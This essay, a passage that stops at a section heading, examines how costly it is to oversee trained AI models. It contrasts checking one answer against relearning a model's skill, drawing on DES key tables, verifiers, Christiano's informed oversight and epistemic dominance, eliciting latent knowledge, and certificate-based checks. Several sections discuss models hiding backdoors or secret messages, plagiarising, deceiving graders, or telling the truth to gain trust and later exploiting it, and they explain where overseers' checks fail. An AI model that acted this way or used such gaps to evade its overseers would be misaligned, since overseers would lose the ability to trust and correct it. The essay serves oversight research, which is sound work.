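# The Cost of Overseeing a Trained Model: Checking Single Answers or Relearning the Whole Skill

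## Training cost, solving cost and checking cost

A trained AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. A computer runs the program on data, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights stay fixed and the program uses them to answer new questions.

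People use such answers to write software, plan experiments and prove theorems, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept each one. The overseer can be a person, a team or another automated system. An answer can rest on far more computation than the overseer could ever carry out, so an overseer who had to repeat that computation would accept almost nothing. Often, though, the overseer only needs to know whether one particular answer is right. Checking this can take far less work than learning to produce the answer, but sometimes it takes at least as much.

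### Paying once, answering many times

In machine learning, to amortize computation is to spread it over many similar problems. Amos (2022) explains in *Tutorial on amortized optimization* that a system can do this by training a network to predict the solutions instead of solving each problem from scratch. In one of his examples, a network compresses images of handwritten digits into short codes. Finding the best code for an image is a small optimization problem. Solving a batch of 1,024 of these from scratch takes about 8 seconds, while the trained network produces solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds.

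Amos calls a model fully amortized when it maps a problem straight to a solution without evaluating the objective, the score that defines a good solution. Such a model gives a quick answer without showing that the answer is good. An overseer who has the objective can score the answer with a single evaluation, but a good score does not rule out a better solution.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, spread the computation of training over many uses on a much larger scale. They read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of data, while running the finished model takes about two. Training therefore takes only three times as much computation per token as use, but it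 involves far more tokens than any single answer. Whatever its size, a model trained on ten trillion tokens uses as much computation in training as it would to write 60 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

The gap between training and answering is larger for recent models. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a frontier model takes about 10²⁶ operations and a single response about 10¹⁴, a trillion times fewer. The figure for a response matches an earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), which multiplies 500 tokens by two operations per active weight and 100 billion active weights, a deliberately high guess at the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models that reason at length before replying use more operations, but training would still take about a billion times as many as an answer a thousand times as long. Weights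 do not wear out, so the amount of training needed stays the same however many answers the model gives.

### Holding the data without the consequences

Much of the training data is public text, and an overseer could in principle have all of that text. The overseer still wouldn't match the model, because data can determine the answer to a question even when nobody who has the data can work it out. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the example of chess, where a person can know all the rules without knowing whether White has a forced win. The rules determine the answer, but computing perfect play from them would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for the assumption that someone who knows certain facts also knows everything that follows from them, which is not true of any actual person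 or computer.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program, makes the same point from the side of learning. It used no human games, only the rules and a training procedure, both of them easy to describe, and it reached superhuman play with a large network. By the two classical measures of information, Shannon's entropy and the length of the shortest description, it gained next to nothing, since a deterministic computation cannot add information in either sense. Finzi and colleagues put the fault in the measures, which assume an observer with unlimited computing power, and propose one that depends on the observer's budget. Fix a limit T on running time. Among all programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within that limit, take the one that minimizes

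|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the average number of bits it takes to spell out the data with the program's help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that an observer with budget T can extract. The other term is what still looks random to that observer. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret seed of k bits into a long string of n bits, is an extreme case. By Shannon's measure the string holds k bits. To an observer with feasible computing time and no seed, it looks like nearly n bits of noise.

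Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the paper proves only that some data have epiplexity, its measure of structure, that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. For the much larger amounts in real data, it relies on estimates from training runs. But the gap between overseer and model doesn't depend on the exact amount. Two parties with the same file and different computing budgets can know very different things, and an overseer with all the public text still lacks the computation that went into the weights.

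### The four quantities

Four letters are enough to state the overseer's problem.

- R, the rederivation cost, is what the overseer would pay to regain the model's skill, either by training again or by working out the knowledge in terms people understand.
- s, the solving cost, is what it costs to answer one case without the model.
- c, the checking cost, is what it costs to decide, to a stated reliability, whether one given answer is right.
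- N is the number of answers the overseer has to cover.

For a frontier model, R is large even in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost about 490 million dollars and took 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An overseer without the recipe would pay more, because it would also have to run experiments to find one. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at each of three developers, and that much of the rest went to experiments and dead ends. Retraining also gives the overseer a second set of weights that is no easier to read than the original. The cost of working out the model's knowledge in human terms is harder to estimate.

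An overseer can judge a single answer without ever having the skill that produced it if c, the cost of checking the answer, is much smaller than R, the cost of relearning the skill. When c is close to R, the overseer has to acquire the skill to judge the answer.

The solving cost s should not be used as a stand-in for the training cost R or the checking cost c. When a question has a single right answer, c cannot exceed s by much, because the overseer can always solve the case and compare. This fails when several answers are acceptable, since two sound bridge designs may look nothing alike. Nor can s exceed R by much, because the overseer could solve a single case by relearning the whole skill. But s can be far below R, and c far below s. A chess network that learned from a search program's evaluations has a high R but a low s, because the search program can still evaluate any one position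 afresh. Factoring a large number takes far more computation than multiplying the factors back together, so c is far below s. An overseer who considers only R will miss that solving or checking a single case can take much less work. The number of answers, N, also matters because a check that takes little work for one answer may take too much when repeated billions of times.

### A table of cipher keys

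Cryptography offers an example that involves no learning and has numbers anyone can recompute. Hellman (1980), in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, considered an attacker who wants to recover keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher. DES turns a 64-bit block of text into another 64-bit block using a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 7 × 10¹⁶. The attacker has the encrypted form of one block whose text is known, such as eight blanks. Almost always, only one key fits that pair, but the obvious way to find it is to try every possible key.

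Trying every key again for each new target repeats the same work, and a complete list of results would need 2⁵⁶ entries. Hellman's method needs less computation per target than the search and less storage than the list. The attacker picks a random key, encrypts the known block under it, cuts the 64-bit result down to 56 bits, and uses those as the next key. Repeating this step produces a long chain of keys, and the attacker stores only the first and last. Many chains, spread over many tables with a different way of cutting down the 64 bits for each table, cover most of the possible keys. Building them takes about 2⁵⁶ encryptions, the same as one exhaustive search. Hellman estimated that this would take 1.1 years on a machine with 10,000 encryption units.

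To find a new target's key, the attacker cuts the intercepted encrypted block to 56 bits and applies the chain step until the result matches a stored endpoint. The attacker then goes back to the start of that chain and runs it forward to the key just before the intercepted value. Hellman sets the length of a chain, the number of chains in a table and the number of tables each to the cube root of the number of keys. The number of steps for one lookup and the number of stored words are then both about the two-thirds power of 2⁵⁶, or some 170 billion.

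Chains can merge, so a match may be a false alarm. By Hellman's bound, each table produces at most about half a false alarm on average, or up to 200,000 wrong candidates across all the tables in a single lookup. The attacker rules them out by deciphering the intercepted block under each candidate key and checking whether the known text appears.

| Step | Cost in encryptions | What it illustrates |
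|---|---|---|
| Building the tables | about 2⁵⁶ | R |
| Finding one key without the tables | up to 2⁵⁶, half that on average | s |
| Finding one key with the tables | about 2³⁷, with about 2³⁷ words of memory | the owner's own price per answer, like one run of a trained model |
| Testing a proposed key | 1 | c |

In this case s is about as large as R, because finding a single key without the tables takes about as much work as building them. Checking a key still takes one encryption, so an overseer who receives a key from the owner of the tables can check it without the tables or a search.

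Hellman's estimates show how the cost per key depends on N. He estimated roughly 10 dollars a key, compared with 5,000 by exhaustive search, but only if the attacker had enough targets to keep a machine costing about 4 million dollars busy for years. Finding some 800 keys by exhaustive search would cost as much as the machine. Amirazizi and Hellman (1988), in *Time-Memory-Processor Trade-offs*, later showed that the usual trade-offs have no asymptotic advantage over exhaustive search, meaning none as the number of possible keys grows without limit. This result concerns the cost of finding a key and does not change the cost of testing one. The approach is still used for DES keys, whose size is fixed. Losby (2026), in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1*, released tables for an outdated login protocol that make it possible to find a key in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than 600 dollars.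 People who download the tables pay for lookups but for no part of R.

### Verifiers, and how much error to allow

Recovering a key is a search problem, which means finding something that meets an easily tested condition. Aaronson's essay gives the example of a mathematical proof, which may be hopeless to find even when it is routine to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Similarly, most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 faster than they can find the prime factors of 1591. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be tested in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that finding a solution is sometimes fundamentally harder than testing one, but nobody has proved it. Some tasks also lack an efficient test. For example, no one has an efficient procedure for recognising great poetry, which would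 turn writing it into a search problem.

A verifier is a procedure that takes a question and a proposed answer, sometimes with extra material from whoever supplied the answer, and accepts or rejects the answer. A useful verifier accepts right answers and is sound, meaning it accepts a wrong answer only with small probability, whatever the supplier does.

The clause about the supplier matters because soundness has to hold even against a supplier who is trying to deceive the overseer. Suppose that DES scrambles blocks as if at random. A wrong key picked blindly then passes the test on one known block with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. But a deceptive supplier could search all 2⁵⁶ keys for a wrong one that passes, and the chance that one exists is about 2⁵⁶ × 2⁻⁶⁴, or 1 in 256. Testing the key on a second known block takes one more encryption and lowers that chance to 2⁻⁷², about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. The definition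 of c includes a stated reliability because an overseer who wanted certainty would have to rule out every other key, which would raise c back to 2⁵⁶.

Verifiers that make random choices can make the same kind of tradeoff. If one run accepts a wrong answer with probability at most one half, however the supplier prepared it, then k runs with fresh random choices all accept it with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Twenty runs reduce this probability to below one in a million and take twenty times the computation of one run. An overseer with more answers to check needs a lower error probability. At one in a million, about a thousand out of a billion wrong answers would still be accepted, and ten more runs per answer would reduce that to about one.

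All of this depends on the runs being independent. A computer can make them so by drawing new random numbers each time, but a human reviewer who overlooks a subtle mistake once is quite likely to overlook it again, and colleagues with the same training may overlook it too. When people do the checking, the overseer has to measure the error rate, and repeating the check may do little to reduce it.

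## Why an overseer might need everything the model knows

A check protects the overseer only against the faults it tests for. One or two decryptions are enough to test a DES key, because the overseer needs the key only to decrypt. Other answers can pass every test the overseer thinks of and still have a fault that only the supplier could point out. Because of such cases, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have asked for an overseer that knows everything the model knows.

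### Copying and detecting a copy

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the informed oversight problem. An overseer that trains an AI system by rewarding good actions may be unable to tell which actions are good, even if the overseer is more capable than the system. In Christiano's example, the overseer wants original art and cannot distinguish it from plagiarism. The system needs only one existing work to make a copy, but the overseer may have to compare the result with every work the system could have used. If the system has access to a million stories and retells one under new names, even a much cleverer overseer doesn't know which story to look for.

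*Informed oversight*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, reduces the problem to puzzles. In one, the system gives the overseer part of a filled-in sudoku, and the overseer wants to know whether that part belongs to a complete solution. The overseer can solve the sudoku, but if the puzzle has many solutions, most won't match the part it received. In another, the overseer wants a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it, but cannot tell which pictures contain one.

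A comment under the entry points out that the system can justify its sudoku fragment by revealing the whole grid, but no short proof can show that the cat picture contains no message, even though a short proof can show that it contains one. Similarly, anyone who has the source can prove that a story was copied, but the writer of an original story has no comparable way to prove that it wasn't.

One response is to make up for a low chance of detection with a large penalty, as Saunders proposes in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. If copying gains the system an extra reward g, and the overseer catches it with probability p and imposes a penalty P, copying lowers the system's expected reward once pP is greater than g. An overseer who compares each story with one of the million, picked at random, catches a copy one time in a million, so the penalty has to be more than a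 million times the gain. Saunders assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the concealment. He also assumes that the system correctly models the rewards, which is a strong assumption when the penalty may never occur during training. The scheme only changes the system's incentives, so a copied story that does reach the overseer will almost certainly pass.

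Christiano later gave an example from computer security. Someone who watches the bits a program sends across an interface learns almost nothing about whether those bits will do harm, so even a mundane gap in the overseer's understanding could hide an attack. He therefore wanted the overseer to know everything the system knows, which is a much stronger condition than being more capable overall.

### Epistemic dominance

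*Towards formalizing universality* (Christiano, 2019) tries to make this condition precise. It first has to say what it means for a computation to know something. A computation has no list of beliefs to look up, so Christiano allows every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If a chess program is trying to win, an observer can infer from its moves that it treats a certain line of play as won for Black. If a program outputs 1 for 113327, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, an observer can say that the program knows it is prime. Christiano leaves "reasonable" informal, but the method of ascribing beliefs must not itself do the difficult reasoning. The overseer's beliefs are easier to find, because they are the answers it gives when asked.

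Even a better-informed overseer cannot estimate every quantity more accurately than the model, because true information moves some estimates away from the truth. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient smokes will raise the estimated risk of lung disease, even if that patient never gets it.

Christiano's definition relies on trust instead. Write 𝔼¹ for the overseer's expectations, 𝔼² for those ascribed to the model, and 𝔼 for those of an observer who compares the two. From the observer's point of view, 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

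𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)].

Φ stands for anything the observer might learn about the two sets of beliefs. "Nice" means roughly that Φ is simple to define and meets a continuity condition, which helps avoid paradoxes when X depends on the beliefs. The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is what the observer then expects the overseer's estimate to be.

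Suppose X is 1 if a bridge will stand for fifty years and 0 if it won't. The observer learns that the overseer gives the bridge a 90 percent chance and the model gives it 20 percent. Under dominance, the observer's estimate has to be 90 percent. If the observer would lower that estimate to 60 percent because of the model's, the model's estimate must contain information the overseer has missed.

The overseer epistemically dominates the model when the overseer's beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that anyone could reasonably ascribe to the model. Such an overseer would be hard to deceive. If the model proposed a computer design with a working backdoor, the overseer would know about the backdoor. But the definition depends on who is comparing, because an observer who knows a fact the overseer lacks cannot regard the overseer as dominant. Christiano hoped a better definition would remove this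 dependence.

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because a larger computation can always contain more. Christiano therefore asks for a family of overseers, one for each computation, each only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees. He calls such a family ascription universal. When the computation includes the training of a model, the overseer needs compute on the scale of the training run, even if the question is small.

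### Programs found by search

Christiano considers the objection that an overseer could ignore whatever it doesn't understand. If nobody has a reason to trust some rule of thumb inside the model, the observer won't trust it either, so the overseer loses nothing by leaving it out. If there is a reason to trust the rule, the overseer can use it too.

Machine learning is a problem for this objection because it gives us a reason to trust a result without explaining it. Christiano's example is a computation that takes labelled images, searches over simple programs until it finds one that predicts the labels well, and runs that program on a new image. The observer expects the result to be accurate because the program did well on the labelled images. To dominate the computation, the overseer has to work out everything that the program's internal steps imply about the new image, even though nobody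 designed those steps or can explain them.

How hard this is depends on the program. Suppose the search has found one that makes short deductions from general rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. An overseer with the data can follow the deductions and see that the rules account for the past cases. Bayes' rule gives more weight to hypotheses that made the observations likely, so the overseer can then come to trust the rules and whatever follows from them.

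A program that simulates a room atom by atom takes more work to oversee. The overseer can confirm the physics in the same way, but if Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation also contains a great deal of information about them. To extract it, the overseer has to find out how arrangements of atoms correspond to people and their actions. Christiano calls a proposed correspondence a bridging hypothesis. He hopes finding the right one is not much harder than finding the simulation was.

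His hardest case is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It fills in a square table of numbers subject to a list of constraints, chooses the table with the largest determinant, and reads the forecast from one corner. The constraints make sense if each row stands for an uncertain fact and the entry in row i and column j is the probability that facts i and j are both true. For example, if i and j together imply k, the entry for i and j cannot be larger than the entry for i and k. But the rows are not labeled. An overseer can easily learn that the corner entry is a good forecast, but would still have to discover what the other rows refer to and whether to believe them.

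Christiano could give a kind of argument for why such tables tend to be accurate, because he built the example. An overseer who found the program in a trained model would still have to find that argument, which might be much harder than finding the program. Christiano didn't expect every good method of reasoning to have a clean argument behind it. He thought a careful Bayesian reasoner could probably learn to trust the right reading of the table anyway, but he called this discussion speculative and still worried most about opaque computations that "just work".

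### The Ramanujan exchange

Zhu (2019) applied the idea to a human example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is Christiano's proposal for an idealised overseer. A person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, who can pass parts of it to further copies. All the reasoning in HCH is explicit because someone has put each step into words. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, by contrast, was famous for sudden insights he couldn't explain. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them.

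In one story, Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such puzzles. He said that when he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and the answer came to him.

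An overseer can check the answer, n = 288 and x = 204, without any such insight. The condition on the houses reduces to x² = n(n+1)/2, and both sides equal 41,616. Somebody who had never heard of continued fractions could also solve the puzzle by trying all 451 possible values of n. Checking takes a few arithmetic operations and solving takes a few hundred trials, so c and s are both far smaller than the work needed to acquire Ramanujan's skill.

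Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results but doubted that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them. As far as he knew, no mathematician since had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. He thought HCH would have to reproduce that style to be ascription universal, though he said he might have misunderstood the requirement.

A reader objected that the stories about Ramanujan exaggerate. An experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the house puzzle leads to Pell's equation, a well-known equation with a standard solution using continued fractions. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan wrote before he went to Cambridge, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Ramanujan may therefore be a poor example of reasoning that cannot be put into words, but Zhu's question also applies to an AI theorem prover,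 whose weights contain no worked steps.

Wei Dai replied under Zhu's post that HCH would presumably have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover to learn how and why it works, and then reason in the same way. He found this plausible but doubted Christiano's assumption that HCH with a computing budget of kN, where k is a small constant, would dominate any computation that HCH could simulate with a budget of N. Dai thought the budget might have to grow faster than in proportion to N, or even faster than any fixed power of N, because the overseer might have to disentangle convoluted algorithms and develop new theory, such as how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. If the budget grew as the square of N, overseeing a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 10⁵² operations.

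Dai also argued that an overseer who understood everything a model was doing throughout its training would in effect be writing the program by hand, one small adjustment at a time. Ordinary programming would probably be more efficient, and machine learning outperforms ordinary programming on the tasks in question. He therefore saw little hope that training under such an overseer could compete with machine learning in general.

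Another commenter suggested a weaker rule for some uses of HCH, under which any computation the overseer cannot understand within kN steps counts as problematic. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes the drawback of refusing whatever one doesn't understand. Suppose an AI system recommends a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument that the people in charge can't understand. They can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse it and permanently give up much of what AI could do for them.

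In a related thread, Christiano answered Dai that the overseer needs to understand what facts the model knows, which is less than fully understanding what the model does. He gave the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A person with the data probably knows everything the fitted line captures, but designing that line by hand is much harder than running the regression. On this view, the overseer doesn't need to be able to build the model.

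He also allowed the overseer to rely on an intuition because it works. If a process P has produced true statements every time somebody checked, the overseer can conclude that P outputs true statements and trust a new one. A rival hypothesis, that P outputs true statements only in the cases the overseer can check, predicts the same record. By Bayes' rule, the record therefore leaves the relative odds of the two hypotheses unchanged, however long it gets. The overseer can dismiss the rival only if it was less plausible to begin with.

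Dai worried that the rival hypothesis might keep a probability of almost 50 percent. Christiano questioned the figure and said that a process that was merely unreliable outside the checked cases would probably not be catastrophic. He saw the serious danger in a process that tells the truth to earn trust and later exploits that trust. Something happens inside such a process that its outputs don't show, and Christiano's overseer would have to know about it.

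### When training is cheaper than science

Even if the overseer needs only the facts the model knows, acquiring them could take more computation than training did. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could happen, using the example of a model that predicts what a camera in a vault will show after a given series of actions. People want to know whether a diamond is still in the vault, which they can't learn from the picture if someone has tampered with the camera. The researchers suppose that the model and the people each have a network of variables joined by probabilities, and that the model's includes things the people have never thought of.

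One proposed remedy is to have AI assistants do science on people's behalf, running experiments, suggesting hypotheses and explaining the results until people know everything the model knows. Christiano and colleagues object to this under the heading "gradient descent is more efficient than science". Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small adjustments to the weights that don't correspond to the steps by which people learn, so there is no reason to expect the two processes to acquire the same knowledge with the same effort. Either could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge. So it is plausible that assistants good enough to pass on all the model's knowledge would take much more computation to train than the model itself.

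They use the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think a model that can break down and explain why a particular protein folds as it does could well cost significantly more to train than a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. In such a future, the best way to understand biology might be to train large networks on it, and people might know nothing about the networks except that they predict well.

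The AlphaFold comparison is an intuition about how much computation oversight would take, not a measurement. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in every case and takes only a little more computation than ordinary training, so they reject a proposal over a single plausible failure. An overseer judging a single predicted protein shape has an easier task, because they can decide whether the protein has that shape without explaining why it folds that way.

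If gradient descent learns so efficiently, perhaps people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. In imitative generalization, a system learns to predict what people, with AI assistance, would forecast after making any given change to their beliefs about how the world works. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts. The hope is to find the best picture of the world that can be reached with as much computation as the original training run used, not merely the best that science could reach with the same amount.

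The proposal runs into an obstacle the researchers call ontology mismatch. An ontology here is the set of things someone uses to describe the world. People want a change that adds to what they know, such as a better account of transistors, and leaves "diamond" and "robber" with their old meanings. The change that gives the best forecasts might discard those variables. People could then predict the camera's pictures extremely well and still have no way to tell where the diamond is.

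Christiano and colleagues don't think this settles the matter, because having the finished network is an advantage. They compare it to aliens giving us the code of a simulation we live in. Civilisation might need tens of thousands of years to discover the simulation's rules unaided, but people who had the running code might need only a few years to recognise which parts of it correspond to ordinary objects. However, the researchers have no general account of how people would know they had found the right correspondence, which is again the problem of bridging hypotheses.

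### Retraining and understanding

Retraining the model and working out its knowledge in human terms both take R, but they give the overseer different things. If the overseer didn't trust the original weights enough to accept an answer from them, it has no better reason to trust the retrained ones. It can compare the two models' answers, but if the second model repeats any given mistake of the first with probability q, the comparison will miss that mistake with probability q.

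There is reason to expect q to be large. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for alignment research, warns that shared weights, data and training processes could make AI outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. A model retrained by the same recipe would share the original's data and training process, though not its final weights. Different data or a different method might lower q, but the overseer could measure the improvement only on questions whose answers it already had some way to check.

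Explaining a model's knowledge in human terms would give the overseer what it wants, but the evidence so far suggests that this can take more work than training the model. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of neural networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on algorithmic tasks. The largest network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. Training a network of that size takes negligible computation, but explaining it took the work of specialists. A model with 100 billion active weights is about three billion times as large.

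That comparison overstates the work Christiano's overseer would have to do, because the overseer needs only the facts a model knows, and ARC chose these networks because they are hard to explain. It still shows that a network that takes few resources to train does not necessarily take few to understand. The resources used to train a frontier model are therefore a poor guide to R for an overseer who needs to know what the model knows, and R could be far higher.

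### The case for checking a single answer

An overseer can avoid both retraining and understanding if it only has to judge an answer. This argument has no single canonical source, so the premises and conclusion below draw on Zhu's concession about Ramanujan, Christiano's replies to Dai, and the general observation that solutions can be easier to test than to find.

1. The overseer has to decide whether to accept one particular answer.
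2. To decide well, the overseer needs to know only whether that answer is correct.
3. For many questions, a procedure can tell correct answers from incorrect ones as reliably as the overseer requires, whoever supplied the answer and however they found it.
4. For many of those questions, the procedure costs far less than regaining the model's skill, so that c is far below R.
5. Therefore, for those questions, the overseer can decide well without retraining the model or understanding it.

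DES keys and the house puzzle satisfy premises 3 and 4, but how common such questions are is an empirical question. A co-founder of the AI research lab Transluce argues in *Oversight Assistants* that in most AI oversight work, discoveries are hard to make but comparatively easy to verify. For example, it is hard to find a situation in which a coding assistant inserts malware into a user's program, but easy to confirm the malware once someone has found it.

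Transluce also found that an overseer can be much weaker in general than the models it competes with. Its researchers trained a specialised model to describe what activates a given neuron in a neural network. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. The specialised model, built from one with 8 billion weights, outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4, which is probably about ten times as large by the post's estimate. According to the post, a model can raise its score somewhat by writing descriptions that suit the language model making the predictions, though spot checks by hand agreed with the scores.

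These examples support premise 4 when the claim is that something is present. It is much easier to confirm that a program contains malware than to confirm that it contains none, and easier to reveal a hidden message in a picture than to show that there isn't one. A commenter on *Oversight Assistants* questioned premise 3 on the grounds that a more capable model could learn to deceive even an overseer that is superhuman at grading outputs. Premise 3 requires soundness, so a procedure that catches only honest mistakes doesn't satisfy it. Premise 4 fails when judging an answer takes the same skill as producing it, as with a translation from Klingon when only the model can read Klingon.

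Premise 2, that correctness is all the overseer needs to know, is the weakest. It holds when the overseer wants a key or the proof of a theorem and will use it for nothing else, but not when someone will act on the answer and the action has effects that the question didn't cover. For example, a computer design can meet its whole specification and still contain a backdoor. A story can meet the overseer's requests for length, humor and quality and still be plagiarized.

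An overseer can always keep premise 2 true by including everything it cares about in the meaning of "correct". The design then counts as correct only if it has no backdoor, and the story only if it is original. But this makes premises 3 and 4 much harder to satisfy, because the overseer now has to rule out faults it may never have thought of. For many of these faults, there is no short proof that they are absent. In the worst case, ruling them out requires the facts that the model used to produce the answer, so the overseer again needs epistemic dominance.

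## Answers that come with evidence a simple procedure can check

An overseer can test a DES key without knowing how the supplier found it. The same is true of any answer that a simple procedure can confirm, either directly or with a certificate, which is extra material the supplier attaches to the answer.

### Checking each output

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before large AI models. They could test a program on a sample of inputs, which gives no mathematical guarantee about the rest, or try to prove it correct on every input, which is hard. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, proposed checking each output instead. A project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, calls this a compromise, since a checker is only as difficult to design as an algorithm for the problem but still gives precise guarantees about the output.

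Suppose a program P should compute a function f, and returns P(x) on the input x. A program checker for f is a procedure that can make random choices and run P on other inputs. For any number k that the user picks, it meets two conditions:

- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
- If P(x) is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

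If P is right on x but wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject. A rejection therefore means that P has a fault somewhere, but P(x) may still be right.

Blum and Kannan also required the checker's running time, not counting the time spent running P, to become a negligible fraction of P's as the inputs grow. This rules out a second program that computes f from scratch. It also forces the checker to work differently from P, which makes the checker less likely to contain the same mistake.

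One of their checkers handles graph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs G and H are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. If P reports that they are isomorphic, the checker runs P again to build a relabelling, then tests it. If P reports that they are not, nobody knows a short certificate that proves this in every case. The checker instead tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen graph, and runs P to compare the result with G. A correct P will report a match exactly when the checker chose G. But if G and H are isomorphic, the shuffled graph looks the same whichever one it came from, so P's answer matches the coin toss only half the time. The probability that a wrong report passes k rounds is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

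### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published an even simpler check, which tests whether two matrices (tables of numbers) have been multiplied correctly. Multiplying two matrices with n rows and n columns by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, which is a trillion for n = 10,000.

Suppose a supplier hands over a table C and claims that C = AB. The overseer picks a column r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br, and then checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. Each of the three products takes n² multiplications, so a round takes 3n², or 300 million. If C is right, the two results always agree.

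If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The i-th number in Dr is that entry times rⱼ, plus a sum that doesn't depend on rⱼ. At most one of the two possible values of rⱼ makes this number zero, so the round catches the error with probability at least one half. If C has a single wrong entry, the probability is exactly one half, because the round catches the error only when rⱼ is 1.

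Twenty rounds with fresh random columns take 6 billion multiplications, about 170 times fewer than the schoolbook method, and miss a wrong product with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, just below one in a million. The overseer can reduce the work further by picking the entries of r from the whole numbers from 0 to 2²⁰ − 1. At most one of those values can hide the error, so a single round of 300 million multiplications gives the same guarantee, though the numbers are larger.

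Both versions need exact arithmetic, because rounding errors would make correct products fail the comparison. The overseer also has to pick r after receiving C. A supplier who knew r in advance could alter C without changing Cr.

### Certificates and duality

Freivalds' check requires only the answer from the supplier. For other problems, the supplier must also attach a certificate, and a program that does this for every output is called a certifying algorithm. For example, the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A program can return 21 along with the numbers −3 and 7, since −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The overseer checks this equation and that 21 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 1071 and 462 must also divide the left side of the equation, so it can't be larger than 21. A supplier who claimed that the answer was 7 could not produce a certificate, because every sum of multiples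 of 1071 and 462 is a multiple of 21.

A certificate can also make up for the main weakness of the trained solvers that Amos describes, which return a solution without evidence of how good it is. Suppose a factory has 24 hours of machine time and 6 hours of finishing time. A batch of tables earns 5,000 dollars and takes 6 machine hours and 1 finishing hour. A batch of chairs earns 4,000 dollars and takes 4 machine hours and 2 finishing hours. A network proposes 2.8 batches of tables and 1.6 of chairs. The overseer can easily confirm that this plan fits within the hours and earns 20,400 dollars, but another plan might earn more.

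To find out how much more, we can price each hour, say at 800 dollars for machine time and 500 for finishing. The hours needed for a batch of tables are then worth 5,300 dollars, and those for a batch of chairs 4,200. Each batch earns less than its hours are worth, so no plan can earn more than the value of all the available hours, which is 22,200 dollars. The network's plan therefore earns at least 92 percent of the maximum. At prices of 750 and 500 dollars, the limit falls to 21,000 dollars and the guarantee rises to 97 percent.

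In general, let x be the plan, p the profits, M the table of hours per batch, b the hours available and y the prices. If x and y contain no negative numbers, Mx ≤ b and yM ≥ p, then

p·x ≤ yMx ≤ y·b.

Mathematicians call these prices a dual solution. The prices can come from anywhere, including a second network. Any prices that meet the conditions give a true limit, though bad ones make it less useful. For linear problems like this one, the best prices give a limit equal to the best plan's earnings, so a supplier who has the best plan can always prove that it is the best.

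This stops working if the factory can only make whole batches. The best plan is then four batches of tables, which earns 20,000 dollars, but no prices bring the limit below 21,000. To prove that this plan is best, a solver usually has to divide the problem into cases and bound the earnings in each. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

### Models trained to prove their answers

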